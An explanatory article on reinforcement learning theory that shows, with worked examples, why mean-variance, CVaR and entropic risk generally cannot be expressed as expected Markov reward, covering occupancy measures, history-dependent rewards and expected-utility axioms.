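# Why risk measures cannot be expressed as expected Markov reward

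## What are Markov rewards and risk measures, and what would it mean for one to express the other?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A designer specifies the task by assigning a number to each situation and action, and the usual theory ranks strategies by the reward they collect on average. Averages ignore spread, so a strategy that earns 1 every time ties with one that earns 0 or 2 on the toss of a fair coin, though many people would prefer the first and some would accept a lower average to get it. Finance and operations research use risk measures to tell such cases apart. For the best-known risk measures, a designer cannot in general get the same effect within the usual theory just by writing a better reward.

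### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines one by finite sets of states and actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each possible next state after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their 2018 textbook, treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The reward an agent has already collected often makes no difference to what happens next. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans. If its battery drains at the same rate however many cans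 it has collected, the state can leave out the count and still be Markov.

As the agent acts, the process follows a trajectory of alternating states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing the actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, so it treats a second visit to a state exactly like the first. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Either kind can be deterministic, choosing one definite action each time, or randomised, assigning a probability to each action. Every stationary policy also counts as a history-dependent policy that ignores the history, but there are far more history-dependent policies. Ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 deterministic stationary policies, whereas the storage that a history-dependent policy needs grows exponentially with the length of the task, as Puterman and Chan point out in *Introduction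 to Markov Decision Processes* (2022). "Policy" without an adjective covers all of these.

A Markov reward is a number r(s,a) that depends only on the current state and action. Adding these numbers along a trajectory, with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones, gives the return G:

G = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10. Tasks that are sure to end can use γ = 1, which means adding the rewards without discounting.

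The return G is random even under a deterministic policy, because the same action can lead to different states. A policy therefore determines a return distribution, which gives the possible returns and their probabilities. The usual objective depends only on the mean of this distribution, E[G]. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) develops methods for optimising a broader class of functions of the return distribution, which includes the mean.

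Two textbook simplifications preserve the expected return but can change its distribution. Puterman and Chan let the reward depend on the next state, then note that under an expected-reward criterion one can replace it by its average over next states. This turns a coin toss between 0 and 2 into a certain 1, two cases that risk measures are meant to distinguish. Wherever risk matters, the lucky and unlucky outcomes therefore need separate states with their own rewards. Puterman and Chan also interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the process survives another step. If rewards are undiscounted and the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, the expected total equals the expected discounted return. But at γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, the discounted return is always 10, while the undiscounted total up to the random stop has mean 10 and variance 90. The mean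 depends on a policy only through its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state.

### Scoring risk

In one of the smallest examples, an agent chooses between "safe" and "gamble" in the start state. Safe leads to a state whose only action gives a reward of 1. Gamble leads, with probability 1/2 each, to a state whose only action gives a reward of 2 or to a state whose only action gives a reward of 0. The task then ends, and γ = 1. Both choices have a mean return of 1. Puterman and Chan make the same comparison in dollars, between a sure $100 and an even chance of $0 or $200, and call a decision maker who is indifferent between the two "risk neutral".

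The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²]. For the sure 1 it is 0. For the gamble it is ½(0 − 1)² + ½(2 − 1)² = 1. The mean-variance objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean,

E[G] − λ Var(G), with λ above 0,

which is the form that Poupart uses in the university lecture *Distributional RL* (2025). With λ = 1 the sure return scores 1 − 0 = 1 and the gamble scores 1 − 1 = 0. This objective has an awkward side, because variance counts good surprises against a policy as heavily as bad ones. Raise λ to 2 and the gamble scores −1, below a sure return of 0, even though the gamble never pays less than 0 and half the time pays 2.

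Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end of the distribution. At level α it is the average of G over its worst α fraction of outcomes. With α = 1/2, the worst half of the gamble is the branch that pays 0, so its CVaR is 0. The worst half of a sure 1 is still 1. Sometimes the fraction cuts through the middle of an outcome, and then only part of that outcome counts: at α = 3/4 the worst three quarters of the gamble take in the whole losing half and a quarter's worth of the winning half, for an average of (½·0 + ¼·2)/¾ = 2/3. The general formula is

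CVaR at level α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du,

where q(u) is the u-quantile of G, the smallest value that G stays at or below with probability at least u. At α = 1 this is just the mean. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) works with an equivalent definition that some readers may find easier to picture. Reweight the probabilities of the outcomes as pessimistically as possible, but never multiply any of them by more than 1/α; the resulting mean is the CVaR. At α = 1/2 the cap is a doubling, which is just enough to move all the weight of the gamble onto 0.

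Entropic risk has the least intuitive formula of the three:

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)], with β above 0.

The exponential gives low returns extra weight, and the logarithm converts the result back to the scale of the returns. With β = 1, the entropic risk of a sure return of 1 is −log(e⁻¹) = 1. For the gamble, E[exp(−G)] = (1 + e⁻²)/2 ≈ 0.568, and −log 0.568 ≈ 0.566, so an agent with this objective would swap the gamble for any sure return above 0.566. A larger β makes the objective more cautious. Entropic risk approaches the mean as β shrinks towards 0 and the worst possible outcome as β grows. For the gamble, it is 0.95 at β = 0.1 and 0.07 at β = 10.

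| | Sure 1 | Fair gamble, 0 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 1 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 1 | 0.566 |

The two returns have the same mean, and all three risk-sensitive objectives rank the sure 1 higher. Higher is better for every quantity in the table except variance. Sign conventions differ between papers. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), for instance, uses half the variance minus the mean, with lower values being better, which is the negative of the mean-variance objective at λ = 1/2. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, write entropic risk with a parameter that is negative for a cautious agent.

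### The reward hypothesis

Much of reinforcement learning assumes that any task can be stated in terms of expected reward. The best-known version of this idea is Sutton's reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", called the reward. Abel, Precup and colleagues began a systematic study of the claim in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), where they trace it to Sutton in 2004 and Michael Littman in 2017. The hypothesis does not specify what the signal may depend on, but the standard choice is the Markov reward.

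Sutton and Barto support the hypothesis with examples. A reward of −1 for every step spent in a maze encourages the agent to escape quickly, and a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw works for chess. These examples are persuasive, but both goals can already be fairly described as doing well on average.

Goals that involve risk are a harder test of the reward hypothesis. Avoiding disaster is a purpose in the ordinary sense, and so is preferring a steady income to an erratic one with the same average. Marthe and colleagues mention healthcare, where good average performance is not enough, and a farmer who wants to know the chance of a harvest below two tons. The farmer is asking about the lower end of a distribution, but the hypothesis allows only for an expected value. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists risk-sensitive goals among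 the standing challenges to the hypothesis.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the reward doesn't have to equal the money or the tons of grain. A designer who dislikes gambles can choose a different reward that makes gambling unattractive. That seems right, so the tie between the sure 1 and the gamble doesn't refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis fails only if no reward can express the designer's dislike of gambles.

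### What counts as expressing a risk measure

In an MDP with reward r and return G, a risk measure scores each policy based on its distribution of G, and these scores order the policies. If we replace r with another Markov reward r′ but keep the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount, expected return under r′ gives a second ordering. r′ meets the strong standard for expressing the risk measure if the two orderings are the same, including ties, and the weak standard if they have the same top-ranked policies.

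In the example above, a single reward meets the strong standard for all three objectives. Let r′ give 1 in the safe state and 0 in both of the states that the gamble can lead to. A randomised policy that gambles with probability p then has expected return 1 − p under r′. Under the original reward, its mean return is 1 and its variance is p, so the mean-variance objective with λ = 1 is also 1 − p, as is CVaR at α = 1/2. Entropic risk with β = 1 is −log(0.368 + 0.200p), which is not linear in p but also falls as p rises. All three objectives therefore rank these policies in the same order as r′ does, with less gambling always better. r′ is a legitimate Markov reward even though it assigns 0 to the outcome that originally gave 2. A Markov reward can therefore express risk aversion in some decision processes. The impossibility results concern other processes, not much bigger than this one, in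 which every candidate r′ fails.

The two standards give different results if the agent can also take a sure 0.5. With the same parameters as before, the mean-variance objective and CVaR both rank the sure 1 first, the sure 0.5 second and the gamble last, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Entropic risk also ranks the sure 1 first, but it scores the gamble at 0.566, above the sure 0.5. A single reward can express all three objectives by the weak standard, because "always take the sure 1" is the best policy for each. By the strong standard, no single reward can express both entropic risk and either of the others, because they rank the gamble and the sure 0.5 in opposite orders.

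Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define both standards but work mainly with the strong one, reasoning that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the order of the others matters. They order only stationary policies. Including history-dependent policies can only make the strong standard harder to meet, since any mismatch among the stationary policies remains. From here on, "express" has the strong sense, until the discussion of whether matching only the best policy is enough.

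The standard concerns only how policies are ranked, so an objective can have a nonlinear formula and still be expressible as a Markov reward. For any objective J and strictly increasing function f, f(J(π₁)) is larger than f(J(π₂)) exactly when J(π₁) is larger than J(π₂), so f(J) and J rank all policies identically. For example, the cube of the expected return is nonlinear, but the original reward expresses it. Marthe and colleagues apply the same fact to entropic risk. Its logarithm and outer factor 1/β form an increasing transformation, so removing them leaves E[−exp(−βG)], which ranks policies the same way. In the running example, this expectation is −0.368 for the sure 1 and −0.568 for the gamble.

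The function must be applied to the whole objective, outside the expectation, because applying it to the return inside the expectation can change the order. For example, the square root of the expected return is 1 for both the sure 1 and the gamble, so they remain tied. But the expected square root of the return is 1 for the sure 1 and about 0.71 for the gamble, so they are no longer tied.

A square in the variance or a logarithm in entropic risk therefore does not by itself prove that a Markov reward cannot express the measure, since some increasing transformation might remove it. A proof of impossibility has to find particular policies whose order no Markov reward can match. It matters whether such a transformation can turn the objective into an expected utility, meaning the average of one fixed function of the outcome. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) make much the same distinction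 in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*. They class the exponential measure with the expected utilities, and CVaR with the "distorted means", which reweight the quantiles of the return.

In general, no Markov reward orders policies the same way as the mean-variance objective, or as CVaR at any level below 1, because neither ordering comes from an expected utility. Entropic risk does order policies by an expected utility, but Markov rewards generally cannot reproduce its ordering either, because the exponential of a whole return does not split into per-step rewards under a fixed discount.

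## Why does a Markov reward register only how often each action is taken?

Expected return is the average of a sum, so it equals the sum of the average rewards at each step. It therefore doesn't reflect whether good steps tend to come together or to be offset by bad ones, which is what risk depends on.

### Expected return as a weighted count of actions

Fix a policy, and write P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) for the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The occupancy measure of the policy is

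d(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

If an agent is certain to take action a in state s only at steps 0 and 2, then d(s,a) = 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 at γ = 0.9. In a process that never ends, the entries of d add up to 1/(1 − γ). Many authors multiply each entry by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as the discounted share of visits. Under the optimal policy in that survey's engine-replacement problem, the starting state's share is 0.6897 with discounting and 0.6667 without, because discounting gives early visits more weight.

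Expected return follows from d in four steps:

E[G] = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)]

= Σₜ γᵗ E[r(sₜ,aₜ)]

= Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a)

= Σₛ,ₐ (Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)) r(s,a)

= Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) r(s,a).

The second line holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms are correlated. The third writes each expectation as a weighted average over state-action pairs. The fourth groups the terms by pair instead of by step, which is valid if there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, or if the task must end within a fixed number of steps. The bracketed sum then equals d(s,a) by definition.

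*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) gives essentially this derivation and calls the result well known. The derivation does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it also covers history-dependent policies. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) states the result in a form that includes them.

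Skalse and Abate split the calculation into two stages. The first turns a policy into a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair. The second multiplies each number by the reward for that pair and adds up the results. A designer who writes a new reward changes only the second stage. So if two policies have the same occupancy measure, they tie under every Markov reward with that fixed discount. (A transition-dependent discount escapes this argument, because the weight on a later reward then depends on the path the agent took to reach it.)

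### The coin-and-choice example

To show that no Markov reward expresses a risk measure, we therefore need only find two policies with the same occupancy measure but different risk. We can construct such a pair using two steps and a coin.

A fair coin decides where the agent starts. The heads state has a single action, which gives a reward of 1, and the tails state has a single action, which gives 0. Both lead to the same junction state, where the agent takes either 1 or 0, and the task ends. There is no discounting for now. Consider three policies:

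- "Repeat" takes whatever the coin gave: 1 after heads, 0 after tails.
- "Reverse" takes the opposite: 0 after heads, 1 after tails.
- "Toss" ignores the coin and picks 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability.

Under each policy, the agent visits heads and tails with probability ½ each, and takes 1 and 0 at the junction with probability ½ each. The occupancy measure is therefore ½ for all four state-action pairs under every policy. But the distributions of returns differ. Repeat ends with 2 or 0. Reverse always ends with 1, because its action at the junction offsets the result of the coin toss. Toss ends with 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼.

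| | Repeat | Reverse | Toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| CVaR, α = 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.76 |

Now let r′ be any Markov reward at all. The expected return under r′ is

½ r′(heads) + ½ r′(tails) + ½ r′(take 1) + ½ r′(take 0),

for repeat, for reverse and for toss. The designer can choose the four numbers freely, but the three policies tie regardless. The mean-variance objective, CVaR and entropic risk all put reverse first, toss second and repeat last. No Markov reward gives that order, so this one example rules out all three measures by the strong standard.

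Reverse scores strictly higher than repeat for every λ above 0, every β above 0 and every α below 1, not only for the values in the table, because reverse has the same return as the sure 1 from earlier and repeat has the same returns as the fair gamble. The example includes the option of taking 0 at the junction so that the risk can change while the mean stays fixed, even though always taking 1 has a higher mean.

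Discounting changes the numbers but not the conclusion. With γ = 0.9, the two entries for the junction shrink from ½ to 0.45 for all three policies, so the policies still tie under every Markov reward. Repeat now returns 1.9 or 0, reverse returns 1 or 0.9, and toss returns 0, 0.9, 1 or 1.9 with equal probability. For repeat, reverse and toss respectively, the variances are about 0.90, 0.003 and 0.45, the CVaRs are 0, 0.9 and 0.45, and the entropic risks are 0.55, 0.95 and 0.73. Raising the junction's reward from 1 to 1/γ cancels the discount and restores the original table.

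Some definitions let the reward depend on the next state as well, as r(s,a,s′). *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) accordingly defines occupancy over triples (s,a,s′). This does not let the reward distinguish any more policies. In an MDP the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the occupancy of a triple is d(s,a) times the transition probability P(s′|s,a). Policies with the same occupancy for every state-action pair therefore have the same occupancy for every triple. In the coin-and-choice example, each action leads to only one state, so including the next state adds no information.

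### Every policy has a stationary equivalent

Repeat and reverse are history-dependent, because at the junction the agent has to know how the coin landed. Toss is stationary. The three share an occupancy measure because of a general theorem: in a finite MDP with γ below 1 and a fixed starting distribution, every policy, however much of the past it uses, has a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. Laroche and colleagues prove this and extend it to infinite state and action spaces. The stationary policy takes action a in state s with probability

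d(s,a) / d(s), where d(s) = Σₐ d(s,a).

Applied to repeat or to reverse, the formula gives probability ½ for each action at the junction, which is toss.

Laroche and colleagues report finding the theorem stated only in unpublished lecture notes, without a formal proof, but it seems to be older than that. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, treat it as known and give half a dozen references, and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites work by Borkar from 1988. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) starts from a related result, the Derman–Strauch Lemma. The lemma states that for any policy, there is one that depends only on the current state and the step number and gives every state-action pair the same probability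 at every step, whereas a stationary policy generally matches only the discounted totals.

The proof is short, and *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) applies it to agents that see only part of the state. It starts from a balance equation. Every visit to a state s either happens at the start or follows a visit to some state s′ one step earlier, and the later visit counts γ times as much. So, with μ(s) for the probability of starting in s,

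d(s) = μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ d(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′).

This holds for any policy. The stationary policy is defined so that d(s′,a′) is d(s′) times the probability that it takes a′ in s′. Substituting this in gives an equation in which the original policy appears only through d. The stationary policy's own occupancy satisfies the same equation. The equation has only one solution, because the total size of the difference between any two solutions is at most γ times itself and so must be 0. The two occupancy measures are therefore equal.

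Laroche and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a single state and two actions, one that loops back and one that ends the task. Suppose γ = 0.9, each loop gives a reward of 1, and a policy loops exactly twice and then stops. Its return is always 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Its occupancy is 1.9 for looping and 0.81 for stopping, so the stationary policy with the same occupancy loops with probability 1.9/2.71, about 0.70, each time. The stationary policy's mean return is also 1.9, but its return varies. About 30% of the time it stops immediately and the return is 0, and occasionally it loops for so long that the return approaches 10. This raises the variance from 0 to about 3.6.

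Under a Markov reward, memory doesn't help an agent, because every policy that uses memory has a stationary equivalent with the same expected return. But memory can help a risk-averse agent considerably. For example, replacing the policy "reverse" with its stationary equivalent lowers the CVaR from 1 to ½.

### The missing correlation

Let X be the reward from the coin and Y the reward at the junction. The variance of the return is

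Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X,Y),

where the covariance Cov(X,Y) is positive if the two rewards tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. X and Y each have variance ¼ under all three policies. The covariance is ¼ for repeat, −¼ for reverse and 0 for toss, which gives the variances of 1, 0 and ½ in the table. The whole difference in risk comes from the covariance.

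A longer task has one such term for every pair of steps. Writing rₜ for the reward at step t,

Var(G) = Σₜ Σᵤ γᵗ⁺ᵘ Cov(rₜ,rᵤ).

Computing the covariance between steps 3 and 7 requires the joint probability of what happens at both steps. The occupancy measure is a sum of single-step probabilities, so it does not determine these joint probabilities. CVaR and entropic risk do not decompose as neatly into covariances, but they also depend on the distribution of X + Y, and therefore on which values of X occur with which values of Y.

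Feinberg and Piunovskiy describe this geometrically. A policy gives a probability distribution over whole trajectories. The occupancy measure is a projection of that distribution, and expected return is a projection of the occupancy measure. Different distributions can have the same projection, which is why repeat and reverse give different distributions over trajectories but the same occupancy measure.

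### Objectives that are nonlinear in occupancy

Markov rewards can only express objectives that are linear in the occupancy measure. This restriction is separate from the loss of correlation, because some objectives depend only on the occupancy measure but are not a weighted sum of its entries.

One of them looks very much like a risk measure. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, pick a state-action pair at random, with probability (1 − γ)d(s,a), and look at its reward. They call the variance of this reward "reward volatility"; per-step variance is a plainer name. It comes to

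(1 − γ) Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) r(s,a)² − ((1 − γ) Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) r(s,a))²,

which is quadratic in d because of the second term.

Per-step variance and return variance can differ greatly. Bisi and colleagues describe a deterministic task in which an agent can keep repeating either of two actions. Both give a return of exactly 0, so the return variance is 0, but the rewards swing ten times as widely for one action as for the other, and the per-step variances are 1/γ and 100/γ. These swings matter to a trader who has to report profit and loss every day, so per-step variance may be the better measure there. The return variance is never more than the per-step variance divided by (1 − γ)², but this limit is loose. At γ = 0.9, it allows the return variance to be a hundred times the per-step variance.

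In the coin-and-choice example, per-step variance cannot be used to compare the risk of the policies' returns. Under each policy, the reward from a randomly chosen one of the two steps is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so the per-step variance is ¼ for repeat, reverse and toss.

*Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, 2020) explains the problem with writing per-step variance as a reward. The natural candidate is r(s,a) − λ(r(s,a) − m)², where m is the average per-step reward. But m depends on the policy, so the candidate reward changes whenever the policy does. The paper's algorithm measures m for the current policy, holds it fixed while solving an ordinary MDP, and then measures it again. Each round uses a legitimate Markov reward, but no single one of these rewards expresses the objective.

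Convex reinforcement learning generalises this by seeking the policy whose occupancy measure minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) function. Zahavy and colleagues list imitating an expert's pattern of visits and exploring as evenly as possible among its uses. Evenness usually means high entropy, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that the entropy of the policy's choice of actions is a strictly concave function of occupancy. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the goal is to use both equally often. If a Markov reward makes the fifty-fifty policy optimal, it must give the same reward for both actions, and then every other policy is optimal too. Zahavy and colleagues use this argument to prove that some convex objectives match no fixed Markov reward, even if the two only have to agree on which policies are best. The "reward" in their title, *Reward is enough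 for convex MDPs*, is a sequence of rewards that changes during learning.

This flexibility does not help with the risk of the return. Any function of d, convex or not, has the same value for repeat as for reverse, because d is the same for both. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives, but they rank only stationary policies. In that comparison, arbitrary functions of occupancy are among the most expressive, well above reward machines, whose rewards depend on a small memory of the past. When history-dependent policies are included, however, a reward machine can reward two policies with the same occupancy differently, which no function of occupancy can do.

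Restricting the policies to stationary ones weakens the coin-and-choice argument. Toss is the only stationary policy of the three, and Subramani and colleagues prove that stationary policies with the same occupancy measure also have the same distribution over trajectories. This is because dividing d(s,a) by d(s) recovers a stationary policy's action probabilities in every state it can reach. Among stationary policies, then, the risk of the return is a function of occupancy, and a proof that no Markov reward can express it has to rely on its nonlinearity instead.

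A task with a single choice is enough to show that no Markov reward can reproduce how mean-variance or CVaR orders policies. Suppose the agent takes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, after which the task ends. Any Markov reward r′ scores this policy as p r′(take 1) + (1 − p) r′(take 0), which is linear in p. The mean-variance objective with λ = 2 is p − 2p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0, −1/8 at p = 1/4 and 0 again at p = 1/2. CVaR at α = 1/2 is 0 for every p up to 1/2 and then rises to 1. Both measures give p = 0 and p = 1/2 the same score. A linear function with equal values at two points is constant, so it cannot reproduce either ordering. Entropic risk with β = 1 equals −log(1 − 0.632p), which increases with p, as the expected return does under the original reward, so a Markov reward can reproduce its ordering in this task.

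## Would a reward that depends on the whole history work?

In the coin-and-choice example, the junction state doesn't record how the coin landed, so a Markov reward must be the same for taking 1 after heads as after tails. Letting the reward depend on the whole history, up to and including the current action, removes that restriction. A reward of 1 for doing the opposite of the coin and 0 for copying it gives reverse an expected total of 1, toss ½ and repeat 0, which is the order that all three risk measures give. History-dependent rewards can also express entropic risk over all policies, but they cannot express variance or CVaR in general.

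### Paying the change in utility

Suppose a designer has a function u that assigns a utility to every history, including unfinished ones, and wants to rank policies by the expected utility of the complete history. Bowling and colleagues turn u into a reward by paying, at each step, the amount by which that step changes the utility:

reward for a step = u(history after the step) − u(history before the step).

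These rewards sum to u(complete history) − u(empty history), because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. The value of u(empty history) is the same for every policy.

For example, let u be the square root of the return so far. The same action at the same junction then gives a smaller reward if the agent already has a positive return. In the coin-and-choice example, heads gives √1 − √0 = 1, and taking 1 afterwards adds only √2 − √1 ≈ 0.41. Tails gives 0, and taking 1 afterwards adds 1. The expected totals are 1 for reverse, 0.85 for toss and 0.71 for repeat.

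A history-dependent reward still works with a fixed discount γ, because the designer can divide the reward at step t by γᵗ to cancel the discount. If the slope of u is bounded, the divided rewards are bounded, because the original reward at step t changes the return by only γᵗ times its size.

Entropic risk ranks policies by an expected utility of the return, so a reward that depends on the whole history can express it. However, Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward generally requires a complete record of the history, which a bounded agent or observer may not be able to keep.

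The construction also works in reverse. For any history-dependent reward, let u be the discounted sum of the rewards along a complete history. A policy's expected total reward is then the sum over all histories of each history's probability times its u, which is expected utility over histories. This score is linear in the probabilities of histories, so an agent that tosses a coin to decide between two policies scores the average of the two.

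### Flat and curved indifference sets

The same linearity ruled out a Markov reward for variance and CVaR in the task with a single choice, where the agent takes 1 with probability p. A history-dependent reward fails there for the same reason, because there is no earlier history for it to depend on.

| p | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
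| Mean-variance, λ = 2 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1 |

Of the three risk measures, only entropic risk keeps rising as p goes from 0 to 1, as expected return does. This hardly depends on the parameters. CVaR at any level α below 1 is flat up to p = 1 − α. With payoffs of 0 and k instead of 0 and 1, the mean-variance objective dips whenever λk is above 1, so for any λ above 0, a large enough payoff makes it dip.

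An indifference set contains all the return distributions to which an objective gives the same score. Applying an increasing transformation to the objective changes the scores but not these sets, so if two objectives have indifference sets of different shapes, no increasing transformation can turn one into the other.

Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, draws indifference sets in a triangle. Fix three outcomes, here returns of 0, 1 and 2, and let x be the probability of 0 and z the probability of 2. Each point (x, z) in the triangle is then a return distribution, with the remaining probability on 1. An expected utility is

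x u(0) + (1 − x − z) u(1) + z u(2),

and setting this equal to a constant gives a straight line. Different constants give parallel lines, so the slope of one line determines the whole ordering, apart from which side is better. Entropic risk produces parallel lines of this kind.

For the mean-variance objective with λ = 1, the score is 1 − 2x + (z − x)², and the points with a given score lie on a parabola. For CVaR at α = 1/2, the score is 1 − 2x when neither x nor z exceeds 1/2, so points with equal scores lie on vertical lines. When z exceeds 1/2, the score is 2z − 2x and the lines are diagonal. When x is 1/2 or more, the score is 0, so all the points in that corner of the triangle tie.

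The two objectives also curve in the same direction. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, write CVaR as the largest value, over all thresholds ν, of

ν − (1/α) E[max(ν − G, 0)].

For each fixed ν this is linear in the probabilities, so the maximum over ν is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) makes the corresponding observation for costs, where CVaR is a minimum of linear functions and is therefore concave. The mean-variance objective equals E[G] − λE[G²] + λ(E[G])². Its first two terms are linear in the probabilities and its last is a square, so it is also convex.

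Tossing a coin to choose between two equally good policies can therefore lower the CVaR but never raise it. Suppose one policy returns 1 for certain and another returns 0 with probability 1/3 and 3 otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 1 at α = 1/2. An agent that tosses a fair coin between them gets 0 with probability 1/6, 1 with probability 1/2 and 3 with probability 1/3. The worst half of these outcomes is one third zeros and two thirds ones, so the CVaR is 2/3. Any history-dependent reward that gives the two policies the same expected value would give the coin toss that value too.

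### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s exactly which preferences an expected utility can represent. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The outcomes can be anything, including returns or whole histories. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the four axioms in essentially this form:

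1. Completeness. For any lotteries A and B, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity. An agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence. The agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when it likes "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p above 0.
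4. Continuity. If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u of outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. This u is unique up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number.

Independence is the most important axiom here. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must choose between two coins with the same chance of heads. Both coins give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. By independence, this person should pick the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the axiom to a cancellation law in algebra. In this example, the chocolate cancels because both coins give it with the same probability.

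Variance and CVaR satisfy the other three axioms. Each gives every lottery a number, and numbers can always be compared and never form cycles, so the rankings are complete and transitive. As the agent shifts probability from C to A, both scores change continuously and take every value between those of C and A, so the continuity axiom holds too. They violate only independence, as the coin toss between two tied options shows. Marthe and colleagues note that the quantiles of the return also violate it.

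Preferences that violate only continuity still have a form of expected utility. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that no gain is worth any chance of it, however small. Each utility is then a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order of priority, as a dictionary orders words. Even this form of expected utility requires independence.

### A reversal under CVaR

Let A be a sure return of 1, and let B return 0 with probability 0.4 and 3 with probability 0.6. At α = 1/2, the CVaR of A is 1. The worst half of B has probability 0.4 at 0 and 0.1 at 3, so its CVaR is (0.4·0 + 0.1·3)/0.5 = 0.6, and an agent that maximizes CVaR at this level picks A.

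Now suppose the agent's reward also depends on a fair coin flip. On tails the agent gets 3, and on heads it gets whichever of A or B it chose. With A, the result is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so the worst half is all ones and the CVaR is 1. With B, the result is 0 with probability 0.2 and 3 with probability 0.8. The worst half then consists of probability 0.2 at 0 and 0.3 at 3, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 3)/0.5 = 1.8. The agent now picks B, although the coin added the same 50% chance of 3 to both options.

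Could a clever history-dependent reward reproduce this? For this one tree, yes, since a reward need only make B worth more than A after heads. To defeat every such reward, let the agent choose on tails as well, between a sure 1 and a sure 3. The CVaRs of the four deterministic policies are:

| | Sure 1 on tails | Sure 3 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| A on heads | 1 | 1 |
| B on heads | 0.6 | 1.8 |

A history-dependent reward gives one expected amount for A after heads and one for B. The left column requires the amount for A to be larger, but the right column requires the amount for B to be larger, so no such reward can satisfy both. Whether A or B gives the better CVaR depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails, which is not part of a history in which it landed heads.

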